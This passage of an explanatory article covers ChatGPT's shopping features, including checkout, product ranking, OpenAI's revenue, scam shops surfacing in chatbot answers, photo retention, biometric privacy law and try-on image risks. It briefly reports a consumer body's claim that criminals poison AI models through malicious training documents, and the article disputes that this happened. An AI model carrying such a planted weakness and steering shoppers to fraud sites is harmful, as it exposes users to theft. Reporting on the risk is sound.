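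To test whether virtual try-on changes what people buy and return, OpenAI could hide the button from a random half of its users for a few months, and participating merchants could report the orders and returns from each half after their return periods end. Recording the reason for each return would also help. If try-on images work as expected, fewer people should return clothes because of how they look, while the number who return them for being too small should hardly change.

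## Why is OpenAI building shopping tools, and how does ChatGPT choose products?

People were already shopping with ChatGPT before OpenAI built many tools for it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025), hundreds of millions of people were using it to find, understand and compare products. OpenAI can also earn money from shopping. It has charged merchants a fee on purchases and now sells adverts to retailers. But it has changed its mind about where shoppers should pay, and had largely left payment to the shops by the time try-on arrived.

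### Product listings, then a checkout

When OpenAI introduced product listings in April 2025, a request such as "best 4K monitor under $500" brought up cards with pictures, prices, star ratings and review summaries, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Gains New Shopping Features With Visual Search and More*. Tapping a card opened more details and a link to the retailer. Users didn't need a paid plan or an account.

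OpenAI said at the time that neither advertising nor affiliate deals influenced the results. In an affiliate deal, a shop pays a website a commission for sending it a buyer. One MacRumors reader objected in the comments that OpenAI hadn't addressed the sources ChatGPT drew on. The objection is fair, because many "best monitor" articles earn commission from the products they recommend. ChatGPT could repeat those recommendations even if OpenAI earned nothing from them.

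On 29 September 2025, OpenAI added Instant Checkout, which let people in the US buy from US Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) describes how a purchase worked:

1. The shopper tapped "Buy" and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details.
2. ChatGPT sent the necessary details to the merchant's system.
3. The merchant accepted or declined the order and took payment through its usual provider.
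4. The merchant shipped the item and dealt with any returns.

The two systems communicated through the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), a standard that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe and several merchants. ChatGPT passed on an encrypted payment token that worked only for a specific amount and merchant. A shop that already used Stripe could switch this on with as little as one line of code, and shops with other payment providers could join too.

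ACP is open source, so other companies can build on it. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches Instant Checkout in ChatGPT in US* (2025) reports that merchants had to supply three components, starting with a product feed, a file or data connection that lists a shop's products with their current prices and descriptions. The feed has proved the more lasting part of the standard, because ChatGPT needs good product data wherever the shopper pays.

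Instant Checkout started small. Shoppers could buy only one item at a time, so someone who wanted a coat and a scarf had to check out twice. OpenAI said that more than a million Shopify merchants were "coming soon", among them the clothing brands SKIMS, Spanx and Vuori. (Shopify provides the software behind many online shops.)

Merchants paid OpenAI a fee, which OpenAI described as small, on each completed purchase. Forrester's *Zero-Click Search Comes For Checkout* interpreted this as a big step towards OpenAI becoming an affiliate network like Rakuten and a marketplace like Amazon. Forrester also expected the income to let OpenAI delay selling adverts. About a year later, OpenAI was selling adverts and had stepped back from the checkout.

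### Shopping research

OpenAI next added shopping research, on 24 November 2025, for people who hadn't decided what to buy. ChatGPT asks about the user's budget and priorities, searches the web for a few minutes and shows products as it finds them. The user can mark each one "Not interested" or "More like this". ChatGPT then writes a buyer's guide to the best options and their trade-offs.

At launch, ChatGPT chose products using a small version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained further on shopping tasks. To evaluate it, OpenAI measured the share of recommended products that met the user's requirements, such as price, colour and material. If someone asked for a black wool coat under $200 and got five suggestions, of which one cost $240 and another was polyester, the score would be 60%. This is a useful check on whether ChatGPT follows the request, but it doesn't show whether the list left out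 the best coat for the money.

OpenAI said shopping research did especially well with electronics, beauty, home and garden, kitchen appliances, and sports and outdoor goods. Clothing wasn't on that list, although one of OpenAI's sample requests was for a full-length dress under $250 that resembled one in a picture. Specifications are much less useful for choosing a dress than for choosing a vacuum cleaner.

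### Why did OpenAI move away from Instant Checkout?

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would let merchants use their own checkouts while it focused on product discovery, or helping people work out what to buy. It said it was doing this because the first version of Instant Checkout hadn't been flexible enough.

OpenAI didn't say what merchants had been missing, but the same announcement suggests an answer. Walmart was launching its own app inside ChatGPT, where customers could link their Walmart accounts, use the loyalty programme and pay through Walmart's system. A big retailer has good reasons to want this, because an order placed through another company's "Buy" button may not earn the customer points or let the shop suggest related products, such as socks to go with shoes.

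TechCrunch put it more bluntly in an article that Ammon News reprinted in October 2026, writing that Instant Checkout "ended up not performing well". Neither the article nor OpenAI's announcement gives sales figures. The two explanations are compatible, since a checkout that shops find too rigid will probably have fewer products and fewer sales.

OpenAI repurposed ACP, which merchants now use to share their catalogues and promotions with ChatGPT, either directly or through companies such as Salesforce and Stripe. Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair had connected their products this way by March. OpenAI also made the listings more visual, added side-by-side comparisons, and let users upload a picture to find similar items.

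OpenAI told merchants that this would bring them shoppers who were closer to a decision. Try-on followed six months later and fits the same plan, because it helps people decide and then generally leaves the sale to the merchant.

### Business Hub and Wallet

OpenAI launched two more commercial features in November 2026. The first was Business Hub, on 10 November. According to OpenAI's release notes, it lets the owner or an authorised representative of a business claim that business in ChatGPT. Once the company Persona has checked their identity, they can update the business's information, connect a product feed, and see figures such as how often ChatGPT mentions the business and how many people click through to its website.

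Eligible online businesses in the US can also create an agent that answers customers' questions using information the business supplies. A clothes shop's agent could be a better source than ChatGPT's general knowledge on whether a coat runs small. But the shop has an interest in selling the coat, so a customer might still want to read some reviews.

Three days later, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which brought payment back in a different form. It works with dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI had launched in September. A user saves a card once and can then ask their dot to buy something, such as a sweater. Before the dot pays, the user sees the merchant, items, total and chosen card, and authorises the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. Wallet gives the checkout a substitute card number or similar credential, so neither the dot nor the shop receives the real number. The user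 still earns the card's rewards and keeps its protections for eligible disputes.

Instant Checkout required merchants to connect their systems to ChatGPT before anyone could buy. With Wallet, a dot seems to check out more like an ordinary shopper with a card, since OpenAI warns that some websites may not support purchases by agents. If so, a dot could buy from shops that never signed up, but checkouts designed to block bots could stop it. OpenAI also warns that the user's approval doesn't confirm the order, so users should look for the merchant's confirmation.

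OpenAI is gradually rolling out Wallet to Pro subscribers aged 18 or older in the United States who have an eligible US card and billing address, so most people who try on a coat in ChatGPT will still pay the shop themselves. On 30 November, OpenAI began adding live events, including concerts and theatre, to ChatGPT's search in the US. As with most clothes, users find the event in ChatGPT and buy the ticket on the provider's website.

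### How does ChatGPT pick the products?

To choose which products to list, ChatGPT considers three kinds of information, OpenAI says on its shopping help page:

- **Product data and other content.** Merchants and other companies supply structured data such as prices and descriptions. ChatGPT can also use other third-party content.
- **The model's own first answer.** ChatGPT considers what the model would respond before it looks at any new search results.
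- **OpenAI's rules.** These are its safety standards and its policies on products.

The model's first answer depends on its training, which presumably favours brands that people have written about a lot. If someone asks for a good waterproof jacket, the model may pick a famous outdoor brand before it searches. It could recommend a label that opened last month only if the label appeared in the product data or the search results.

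The user's request affects how much each factor matters. If someone sets a budget of $30, ChatGPT gives more weight to price. If they don't mention money, it may give more weight to reviews or ease of use. It can also consider custom instructions, which are the user's written standing requests, and Memory, which stores details about the user from earlier conversations. In OpenAI's example, someone who has said they dislike clowns may not see clown costumes for their dog.

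OpenAI admits that this can go wrong, because the person might have been happy to see a clown costume. Similarly, a shopper who once complained about an itchy wool sweater might get a list of winter coats without any wool ones. They can tell ChatGPT to include wool, but they may not notice that it's missing. When listings launched in 2025, OpenAI noted that privacy rules in places such as the UK and the EU might restrict some of this personalisation.

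ChatGPT also rewrites some of what shoppers read in a listing. It may simplify titles and descriptions, because merchants often describe the same product differently. It summarises reviews from public websites, which OpenAI doesn't verify. And it generates labels such as "Budget-friendly" and "Most popular" from whatever information it has. "Budget-friendly" may mean only that reviewers often mention good value, so a coat with that label could cost more than the one next to it.

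### How do a shop's products get in?

Merchants on Shopify have the least to do because Shopify Catalog, a database of their products, already supplies their data to ChatGPT. Other merchants can apply to send OpenAI a feed directly, which OpenAI says keeps their product information up to date. ChatGPT can also find products on the open web. OpenAI said its shopping research feature read publicly available retail pages, and it offered merchants an "allowlisting" process to make sure the feature could include them.

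Providing a product feed doesn't guarantee that a product will appear in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT*, Shopify stores may appear when relevant, and customers pay in the merchant's own online store. A Shopify executive said in March that customers could pay in a browser within the ChatGPT app, which may make it look as if ChatGPT is handling the sale.

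Shopify also gives its merchants guidance on order attribution, or working out where an order came from. So these shops may be able to count sales that started in ChatGPT.

Data quality probably matters a good deal to merchants. If one shop's feed describes a coat as "women's, wool, knee-length, navy" and another's page gives only the name "The Amelia", ChatGPT has more information about the first when someone asks for a long blue wool coat, even though the second might suit the shopper better. OpenAI says ChatGPT won't show every available product.

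### Which shop comes first, and at what price?

When a user selects a coat that several shops sell, ChatGPT can show a list of merchants, ranked by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker or primary seller of the item. OpenAI doesn't publish how much each factor counts. It expects to personalise the ranking more in future.

The price on the initial listing typically comes from the first merchant on the list, who may not be the cheapest. Here is an invented example:

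| Position | Merchant | Price | What the shopper sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The coat's maker | $210 | The price on the initial listing |
| 2 | Department store | $195 | Another offer, after opening the listing |
| 3 | Discount shop | $179 | Another offer, possibly with a "Best price" label |

Someone who looks only at the initial listing would think the coat costs $210, but opening it could save them $31. "Best price" covers only the offers available to ChatGPT, and a merchant's new price or shipping terms may take time to appear. If the discount shop charges $20 for delivery and the department store charges nothing, the $195 coat is the cheapest of the three.

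Putting the maker first can help the shopper, because the maker is more likely to have every size and won't sell counterfeits of its own coat. But it may surprise a shopper who expects a price comparison site.

In September 2025, OpenAI also considered whether a merchant had enabled Instant Checkout, according to a statement quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025). In the same announcement, OpenAI said that the fee didn't influence product results and that Instant Checkout items got no preference. These statements seem to conflict, but OpenAI was probably describing two separate rankings. Instant Checkout didn't help a coat get into the results, but it could help one shop's offer for that coat appear above another's.

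OpenAI said it counted Instant Checkout as a factor because doing so improved the user's experience, and a quicker checkout has some value to shoppers. But the merchants offering it were also the ones paying OpenAI a fee. The current help page no longer lists Instant Checkout among the factors.

### What does OpenAI earn from shopping?

OpenAI has disclosed several ways in which it makes or could make money from shopping, but hardly any amounts:

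| Possible source | What OpenAI has disclosed | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Product results | They are not ads | Whether any other commercial arrangement matters |
| Adverts | Retailers can create campaigns from a product feed | How much shopping adverts bring in |
| Instant Checkout | Merchants paid a "small fee" on completed purchases | The rate, and the total |
| Visits to merchants' websites | No referral fee on the shopping help page | Whether any private agreement includes one |
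| Wallet | No fee in the launch note | Whether merchants or card companies pay anything |
| Subscriptions | Wallet requires a Pro plan | Whether shopping features persuade anyone to subscribe |

Adverts are the clearest current source of revenue. According to OpenAI's help centre, a retailer can upload a product feed to Ads Manager and build a campaign from it. A shop's coat might therefore appear in both ChatGPT's unpaid results and a paid advert, though OpenAI says the two are separate.

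It is less clear whether OpenAI earns referral income. OpenAI said in 2025 that affiliate deals didn't influence ChatGPT's results, but that doesn't rule out a commission on products ChatGPT would have chosen anyway. OpenAI doesn't mention such a commission in any of its announcements about listings or try-on, which is some evidence against one, though companies don't always disclose commissions.

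OpenAI doesn't charge separately for try-on, and every image uses some of its computing power. The feature can still make commercial sense if it gives people another reason to start shopping in ChatGPT, where OpenAI can show them adverts and perhaps eventually persuade more of them to use Wallet. This is a guess, as OpenAI hasn't published a business case for try-on.

### What changed on the help page?

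Between 31 October and 5 December 2026, OpenAI removed a reassurance from its shopping help page. In October, OpenAI said that ChatGPT selected product results independently and that they were not ads, "nor influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". By December, only the part about ads remained. Some other wording changed too:

| | 31 October 2026 | 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts | Results are not ads | Results are not ads |
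| Partnerships | No influence on results | Not mentioned |
| Independence | ChatGPT selects results "independently" | Not mentioned |
| Ways to buy | Links to sites for learning more or purchasing | "available ways to purchase" |
| When products appear | When ChatGPT sees them as relevant | When ChatGPT sees them as relevant "for you to buy" |
| Ranking of merchants | Availability, price, quality, maker or primary seller | The same |

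OpenAI gives no reason for the change on the page, and its release notes for those weeks don't mention it. The wording alone doesn't show that partners can now influence what ChatGPT recommends, though that is an obvious worry. Both versions list the same factors for choosing products and ranking merchants, and OpenAI could have deleted the sentence without changing its software.

There are more ordinary explanations. Wallet launched between the two dates, and "available ways to purchase" covers a payment by a dot better than "links to sites" does. The old sentence about partnerships was also hard to defend if taken literally, so a careful lawyer might well have wanted it removed. OpenAI says its arrangement with Shopify helps Shopify merchants' products appear "more accurately and completely". The partnership therefore affects product results, even if no one pays for a higher position.

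Still, the new version drops a promise that shoppers could hold OpenAI to. Its phrase "not ads" is narrower and wouldn't obviously exclude, for example, a deal in which a retailer shares its data on condition that ChatGPT shows its products more often. There is no evidence of such a deal. OpenAI could resolve the uncertainty by restoring the old sentence or explaining what counts as a partnership.

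### Fake shops in ChatGPT's answers

A more immediate risk for shoppers is that ChatGPT may link to a fake shop. Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (June 2026) reported what Ask Silver, a British scam-checking service, found when it asked ChatGPT for popular bags and purses from Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag brand. The answer included products, prices and links to sources, but some of the links led to fraudsters' copies of the brand's website, which offered discounts of up to 80%. Ask Silver also found a fake version of the website of Dunelm, a homeware retailer.

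Russell & Bromley was an easy target because it had gone into administration in January and the retailer Next had bought the brand, so shoppers might not have known which website was genuine. The fraudsters used plausible addresses that combined the brand's name with words like "official" or "London".

OpenAI said it had removed the fraudulent websites from its search index, the collection of web pages that ChatGPT can search. Fraudsters can still register new addresses cheaply, and Ask Silver had found at least four fraudulent addresses for this one brand.

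National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* attributes the problem to criminals who "poison" AI models. The British consumer-protection body cites research showing that a fairly small number of malicious documents in a model's training data can give it a hidden weakness. The research shows that such an attack is possible, but nothing in the statement shows that one happened here. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT searched the web, found a convincing fake site and linked to it. OpenAI's fix also suggests this, since removing a site from a search index wouldn't change a trained model.

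National Trading Standards also says that AI recommendations were sending the fake sites hundreds of visitors a day. It doesn't explain how anyone counted them, how many came from ChatGPT or how many paid. The Ask Silver case shows that the problem exists, but it involved only one question about one troubled brand, so it can't show how common the problem is.

Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, ran a larger test. In *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, Antipov (2026) describes how Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Stüssy. Podqi asked where to buy each brand, which other shops sold it and what its regional websites were. It collected 6,795 answers in two rounds in September 2026, shortly before try-on launched.

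Podqi found risky sites in 8% of ChatGPT's answers, 15% of Perplexity's and 4% of Gemini's. It counted shops impersonating a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses as risky. An abandoned address may be harmless today, but a fraudster can take it over later, and an old ChatGPT answer would then lead to a fake shop.

Podqi counted every mention of a risky site, even when the chatbot warned the user about it. Across all three services, 57% of the answers that mentioned a risky site recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment, and 9% advised against it. ChatGPT warned users most often, in 24% of its answers that mentioned a risky site. That leaves about 6% of all its answers with a risky site and no warning.

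Questions about international shipping or a brand's local website were much riskier than others. The chatbots gave risky addresses in 16% of their answers to these questions, and they sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for smaller ones.

The 8% is probably too high for everyday shopping. Podqi wrote the questions itself and included kinds that chatbots find difficult, such as requests for a list of a brand's regional websites, which most shoppers don't make. It also sells protection against this sort of problem, so it has an interest in finding a lot of it. But Podqi did report that the share of risky answers fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds, which makes the problem look smaller. Antipov doesn't report a cause for the drop.

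Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* gives a lower figure from a different test. The security firm asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of some of the world's largest banks and retail brands, and found malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 responses. The two results are compatible because Netcraft asked only about large companies and didn't include abandoned addresses or ordinary sellers of knock-offs in its description of malicious links.

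OpenAI said in response to Podqi's findings that it continues to improve the accuracy of its answers and its protection against deceptive sites. Google gave a similar response. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that Podqi's chief executive, Trevor West, advised shoppers to check where a result comes from before entering personal or card details.

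None of these tests focused on listings with a "Try on" button. Those listings may be safer than links in ChatGPT's written answers if their data comes from Shopify or directly from a known retailer, but no one seems to have measured this. A good try-on image doesn't show that a shop is real, because fake shops copy photos from real ones and the generator works just as well with a stolen photo. Before paying an unfamiliar shop, it's safer to find the brand's website separately and check whether the address matches.

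## What happens to users' photos, and which laws apply?

OpenAI saves a shopper's reference photo for future try-ons, apparently until the shopper deletes it. It then normally removes the photo from its systems within 30 days. OpenAI doesn't say whether deleting the photo also deletes the try-on images, or whether merchants ever receive the photo. Privacy laws in Illinois and the EU are much stricter about measurements of a face than about ordinary photos, so OpenAI's legal position depends partly on how ChatGPT Images processes faces, which the company hasn't explained.

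### Changing or deleting the photo

To manage a reference photo, the user opens Settings, selects Personalization and then Reference photos, and picks the photo. "Change photo" replaces it and the delete icon removes it, according to OpenAI.

OpenAI gives no retention period in those instructions, but its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) and *US privacy policy* (2026) both state that the company generally removes personal data from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. Users can therefore expect the same for photos they delete.

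OpenAI may keep data for longer than usual to deal with fraud, abuse or security problems, or because the law requires it. In May 2025, for example, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in The New York Times's copyright case against the company. That obligation lasted until September.

OpenAI also makes an exception for data it has already "de-identified and disassociated" from the account, if the user allowed it to use their content for training. This makes more sense for text than for photos, because a selfie without a name still shows the user's face.

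OpenAI doesn't mention an expiry date for unused reference photos, so someone who stops using virtual try-on should probably delete their photo themselves.

### Deleting the photo may leave other copies

Deleting the reference photo probably doesn't delete the try-on images. ChatGPT keeps them under Images, and OpenAI tells users who want to remove an image to delete the conversation where it was made. A shopper who tried on coats in three conversations may have to delete all three conversations.

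Deleting a chat may not remove a user's photos either. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, files that a user uploads or creates can be saved separately in Library or Space, and those copies remain after the chat is deleted. OpenAI also says that some users have a "Recently deleted" area, where they can restore a file or permanently delete it immediately.

Since 4 November, Images 2.6 has let users save reference images and reuse them in later chats, so a shopper's photo might also be stored there. In OpenAI's example, someone saves a photo of their dog as "Pepper" and then asks for a watercolour of @Pepper. These saved images are probably separate from try-on's reference photos, because users name each one and it can show anything, while try-on needs a picture of the shopper. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the two features store photos in the same place.

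Before try-on launched, Android Authority reported that OpenAI seemed to be preparing a "reference photo" that users could upload once, reuse for all sorts of images, and replace or delete. The try-on photo has the same name and controls, so OpenAI may have designed it for general image-making and then used it for shopping as well.

| Copy | How to remove it | What OpenAI leaves unstated |
|---|---|---|
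| Reference photo | Settings, Personalization, Reference photos | Whether the try-on images go with it |
| Try-on image | Delete the conversation in which ChatGPT made it | Whether the "Try on" button always ties the image to a conversation |
| Photo uploaded in a conversation | Delete the conversation and any copy in Library or Space | Whether ChatGPT also keeps it as a reference photo |
| Saved reference image (Images 2.6) | No steps in the launch note | Whether deleting the try-on photo affects it |

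### Does OpenAI train its models on the photos?

OpenAI may use users' photos to improve its models unless the user opts out. The setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, and OpenAI lists images among the content it may use. Users can turn the setting off under Data controls and keep their chat history.

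OpenAI doesn't specifically mention reference photos in these explanations. It describes the setting mostly in terms of conversations, whereas a reference photo appears separately in Settings. The cautious assumption is that OpenAI treats a reference photo like any other uploaded image.

It's best to opt out of model training before uploading the first photo. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out keeps new conversations out of training, so it may not help with photos uploaded earlier. Even after a user opts out, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user gives a response in it a thumbs up or down. A shopper who gives a thumbs down because a try-on image slimmed their waist could therefore make the conversation available for training.

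OpenAI doesn't train its models on temporary chats, and it keeps them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. But it doesn't say whether try-on works in a temporary chat, or whether ChatGPT would still save the reference photo.

Someone may see a user's photo even if the user has opted out of having their content used to improve models. OpenAI allows a limited number of employees and contractors to view user content when they investigate abuse, handle legal matters or help a user who has asked for support. They may also view it to improve models if the user hasn't opted out. OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want anyone to review, though the try-on feature may ask for a full-body photo.

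### Do merchants receive the photo?

Merchants probably don't receive the shopper's photo, since they don't need it. OpenAI has the product picture and generates the try-on image itself, so the merchant only has to receive the order.

OpenAI says it doesn't sell users' data or share their ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. When it launched its shopping research tool, almost a year before try-on, it also said it wouldn't share users' chats with retailers, MediaPost reported. OpenAI has made no equally direct promise about reference photos.

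OpenAI's privacy policy lists "search and shopping providers" among the service providers that may process personal data on OpenAI's instructions. It also says that users can share information with shopping partners, whose own terms then apply. Deleting the reference photo in ChatGPT wouldn't delete a partner's copy, so a shopper who sends a selfie to a partner should check that partner's policy.

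Advertisers may also tell OpenAI about purchases people make from them, and OpenAI uses this information to measure and target adverts for Free and Go users. If a coat's seller advertises in ChatGPT, OpenAI might learn that someone who tried on the coat later bought it.

### What Illinois counts as a face scan

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008. Most American lawsuits over virtual try-on rely on it because it lets individuals sue without showing actual harm.

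The Act covers "biometric identifiers", which include fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It explicitly excludes photographs and physical descriptions such as height and weight. Body shape isn't on the list of identifiers, so a full-body photo doesn't become one just because it shows the shopper's figure.

But companies can't rely on the exclusion for everything they do with a photo. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal judge in Chicago refused to dismiss a case about face templates that Google allegedly made from photos. The judge reasoned that a scan of face geometry can come from a photo as well as from a live face. On that view, the exclusion covers storing a selfie but may not cover measuring the face in it.

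Before a company collects a biometric identifier, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long. It must also get a written release, which can be an electronic signature. The company must publish a retention policy and destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

A person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher. In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan creates a new claim. Under that reading, someone who tried on 20 pairs of glasses might have claimed $20,000 for negligence.

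Illinois changed this in August 2024. A person can now recover at most once from the same company for repeated collection of the same identifier by the same method, so the 20 try-ons would be worth $1,000 in total. But 100,000 users in Illinois could still claim $100 million between them.

### How the try-on lawsuits ended

The cases so far have mostly involved glasses and make-up, and judges have disagreed about them.

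Shoppers sued Louis Vuitton, saying its virtual try-on tool for glasses had captured their face geometry without proper consent. In December 2022, a federal judge in New York let that claim proceed but dismissed another about the company's data retention policy. This early ruling only addressed whether the complaint was sufficient, so it didn't establish that Louis Vuitton had broken the law.

In February 2023, a federal judge in Chicago dismissed a similar case against Christian Dior. BIPA excludes information from a patient in a health care setting, and the judge applied this exclusion to a person trying on sunglasses online because sunglasses protect the eyes, even without a prescription. If other courts agree, Illinois shoppers could have less protection when they try on sunglasses in ChatGPT than when they try on a scarf.

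In November 2022, a judge allowed claims over make-up try-on at Estée Lauder's Too Faced brand to proceed. In January 2024, another judge dismissed a separate case about the company's make-up tools because the shoppers hadn't plausibly alleged that Estée Lauder could use the scans to identify them.

The case against Amazon went further than the others, and in March 2024 a federal judge in Chicago certified a class action for people in Illinois who had used its virtual try-on. The ruling lets them sue as a group but doesn't decide whether they should win.

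### Would these cases reach ChatGPT?

A claim against OpenAI would be harder to make in one respect and easier in another.

It is harder to show that ChatGPT scans face geometry. A typical try-on tool for glasses or lipstick finds points such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the lips to position the product, which is easy to describe as a scan. An image generator like those researchers have published can instead compress the whole photo, including the shopper's coat and the background, into a set of numbers called a latent, and draw a new picture from it. OpenAI could argue that this is no more a face scan than saving a photo as a JPEG, which also compresses it into numbers.

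*Martell v. X Corp.* (2024) offers OpenAI some support. A federal judge in Chicago dismissed a claim about software that makes a digital fingerprint of each uploaded photo to detect illegal images. The judge reasoned that fingerprinting a photo that contains a face didn't necessarily involve scanning the face's geometry.

But some image generators preserve a person's likeness using a face-recognition network, which converts the face into a list of numbers that distinguishes it from other faces. If ChatGPT Images works like this, a court could easily consider that conversion a scan. Since OpenAI doesn't disclose the design, shoppers who sue might have to defeat a motion to dismiss before they could find out.

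Shoppers who sued would have an easier time showing that their data could identify them. Several courts have held that a biometric identifier must at least be capable of identifying someone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against a man who didn't use Facebook, because the numerical "face signatures" Facebook had made from photos couldn't identify him. But most people who use try-on presumably have a ChatGPT account with a name and an email address. In a case about passport photos taken at the pharmacy chain CVS, a judge let the customers' lawsuit continue once they had alleged that they gave CVS this kind of information along with their photos.

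A name on the account doesn't turn an ordinary photo into a scan, so OpenAI still has the better argument if its generator makes no separate representation of the face. If it does make one, OpenAI could have a serious problem with consent, because its US privacy policy of May 2026 doesn't list biometric data among the kinds of personal data it collects. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies, says a September revision mainly concerned adverts and discontinued products. OpenAI could still show users a specific notice when they add a photo, but Oberoi's account doesn't mention one.

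### When a photo becomes biometric data in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any photo of an identifiable person, so a reference photo is personal data. It becomes biometric data only after "specific technical processing" that allows or confirms the person's unique identification. The strictest rules apply when a company processes biometric data to identify someone, which generally means it must get the person's explicit consent or qualify for one of a few other exceptions.

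Under the GDPR's recitals, which explain how to read the regulation, processing photos does not automatically count as processing biometric data. It would be biometric identification if ChatGPT compared a new selfie with the reference photo to check that both showed the account holder. Drawing the same person in a green coat has a different purpose, even if the result looks exactly like them. Try-on therefore probably falls outside the strictest rules, and the case for this is stronger than in Illinois because the GDPR's rule depends explicitly on purpose.

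OpenAI seems to take the same view. Its European policy doesn't mention biometric data. OpenAI relies on its contract with the user as the legal basis for providing the service, and on "legitimate interests" for training models. Legitimate interests wouldn't be enough if OpenAI used biometric data to identify people.

European users still have strong rights over an ordinary photo. They can ask for a copy, have it deleted, and object to its use in training, and OpenAI normally has to respond within a month. A request for a copy of all their data should also cover stored try-on images, so it could help a shopper find out what OpenAI doesn't disclose. The responsible company is OpenAI Ireland for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and OpenAI's American company for those in the UK, although the UK has its own version of the GDPR.

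### Which marks do the images carry?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output so that software can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. This duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. In May, EU negotiators had agreed to give systems already on the market by that date until 2 December 2026. Images 2.5 and 2.6 both came out after August, but OpenAI might have argued that they were updates to an older system and so had until December. That deadline has now passed too, so the duty applies to new try-on images in either case.

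The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's picture. This exemption probably covers brightening a selfie, but almost certainly not replacing a hoodie with a floral dress and drawing the arms that the hoodie was hiding.

OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content, and attaches two marks to images from ChatGPT, apparently everywhere and not just in the EU:

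- **Content Credentials** are the C2PA information about an image's origin, stored in the file. They can disappear when someone takes a screenshot or converts the file.
- **SynthID** is an invisible watermark in the picture itself, which OpenAI uses although its rival Google developed it. It can survive a screenshot or a light edit, but heavy cropping or compression may make it undetectable.

Neither mark contains the user's name or prompt. Anyone can upload a picture to OpenAI's public checking tool, which looks for both marks. OpenAI says it doesn't store these uploads unless the law requires it to, and doesn't train on them.

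Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a second-hand coat really looks the way it does in a picture of the seller wearing it. If the tool finds a mark, an OpenAI product has probably processed the picture, but the tool can't tell whether ChatGPT generated the coat or only removed a lamp from the background. If the tool finds no mark, the picture could still have come from another company's generator or have lost its marks.

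The marks are also invisible to someone looking at the picture. A separate rule in the AI Act requires people to disclose deepfakes, or realistic fakes, but it doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use, so a shopper can send a try-on image to a friend without a label. A boutique that advertises a coat with a generated picture of a real customer may need a label. OpenAI says its hidden marks don't replace any visible notice the law requires.

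## Could the feature harm its users or other people?

Someone could use try-on to make a sexualised picture of a person who never agreed to it, and a generator can also produce such a picture when nobody asked for one. OpenAI has several layers of checks against this and publishes test results for them. Shoppers might also feel worse about their bodies after repeatedly seeing themselves in generated pictures. OpenAI's published safety tests don't cover that, and the most relevant evidence comes from research on avatars.

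### What happened with Google's tool

In May 2025, days after Google announced try-on with the shopper's own photo, The Atlantic tested the tool on pictures of public figures and other people. The tool gave famous men breasts, and it repeatedly enlarged women's breasts or added ones that weren't visible in the original photo. It altered photos of minors in the same way. It also showed a retired head of government in a see-through top, with a fabricated chest.

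The tool did block some swimwear and lingerie, and it blocked photos of young schoolchildren. Google told the magazine that it had strong protections, including blocks on sensitive types of clothing and on photos of clearly identifiable minors. It also said it would keep improving the tool.

The Atlantic was looking for failures, and a handful of examples can't show how often an ordinary shopper would have run into one. Google has also had a year and a half to fix the problem. But the test is relevant to ChatGPT because the journalists got sexual pictures without asking for them. When a generator makes up what the user's original clothes were hiding, it may draw the kind of body that usually models the new garment, whoever is in the photo.

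A filter for bad intentions won't catch this kind of mistake, because the shopper has only pressed "Try on". OpenAI has to check the finished picture.

### Does OpenAI restrict swimwear, children's photos or other people's photos?

Google now excludes lingerie and swimwear from its try-on button and tells users not to upload photos of children. Users may upload a photo of another adult only with that person's permission, and Google holds them solely responsible for getting it.

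OpenAI's instructions for trying on an item contain none of these limits. They refer only to "clothes and accessories", which would normally include a bikini. Some swimwear listings may lack the try-on button, but OpenAI hasn't published a list of excluded categories. It also hasn't published a minimum age for try-on, though parental controls may cover the feature.

OpenAI's general usage policies still apply. In its system card for Images 2.5, OpenAI warns that the model's greater realism "could, absent safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes", including sexual images of real people, and says such images violate those policies. The ability to keep a shopper recognisable in a new coat can also be used to make recognisable images of other people that they would hate.

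Not offering the try-on button for swimwear would reduce the risk, but it would make the feature less useful to people who want to buy a swimsuit, and it wouldn't cover clothes that users upload themselves. OpenAI therefore depends heavily on checking each picture.

### How the checks work

OpenAI starts by filtering explicit material out of the data it uses to train its image models. When a user asks for an image, the request then has to pass three further checks:

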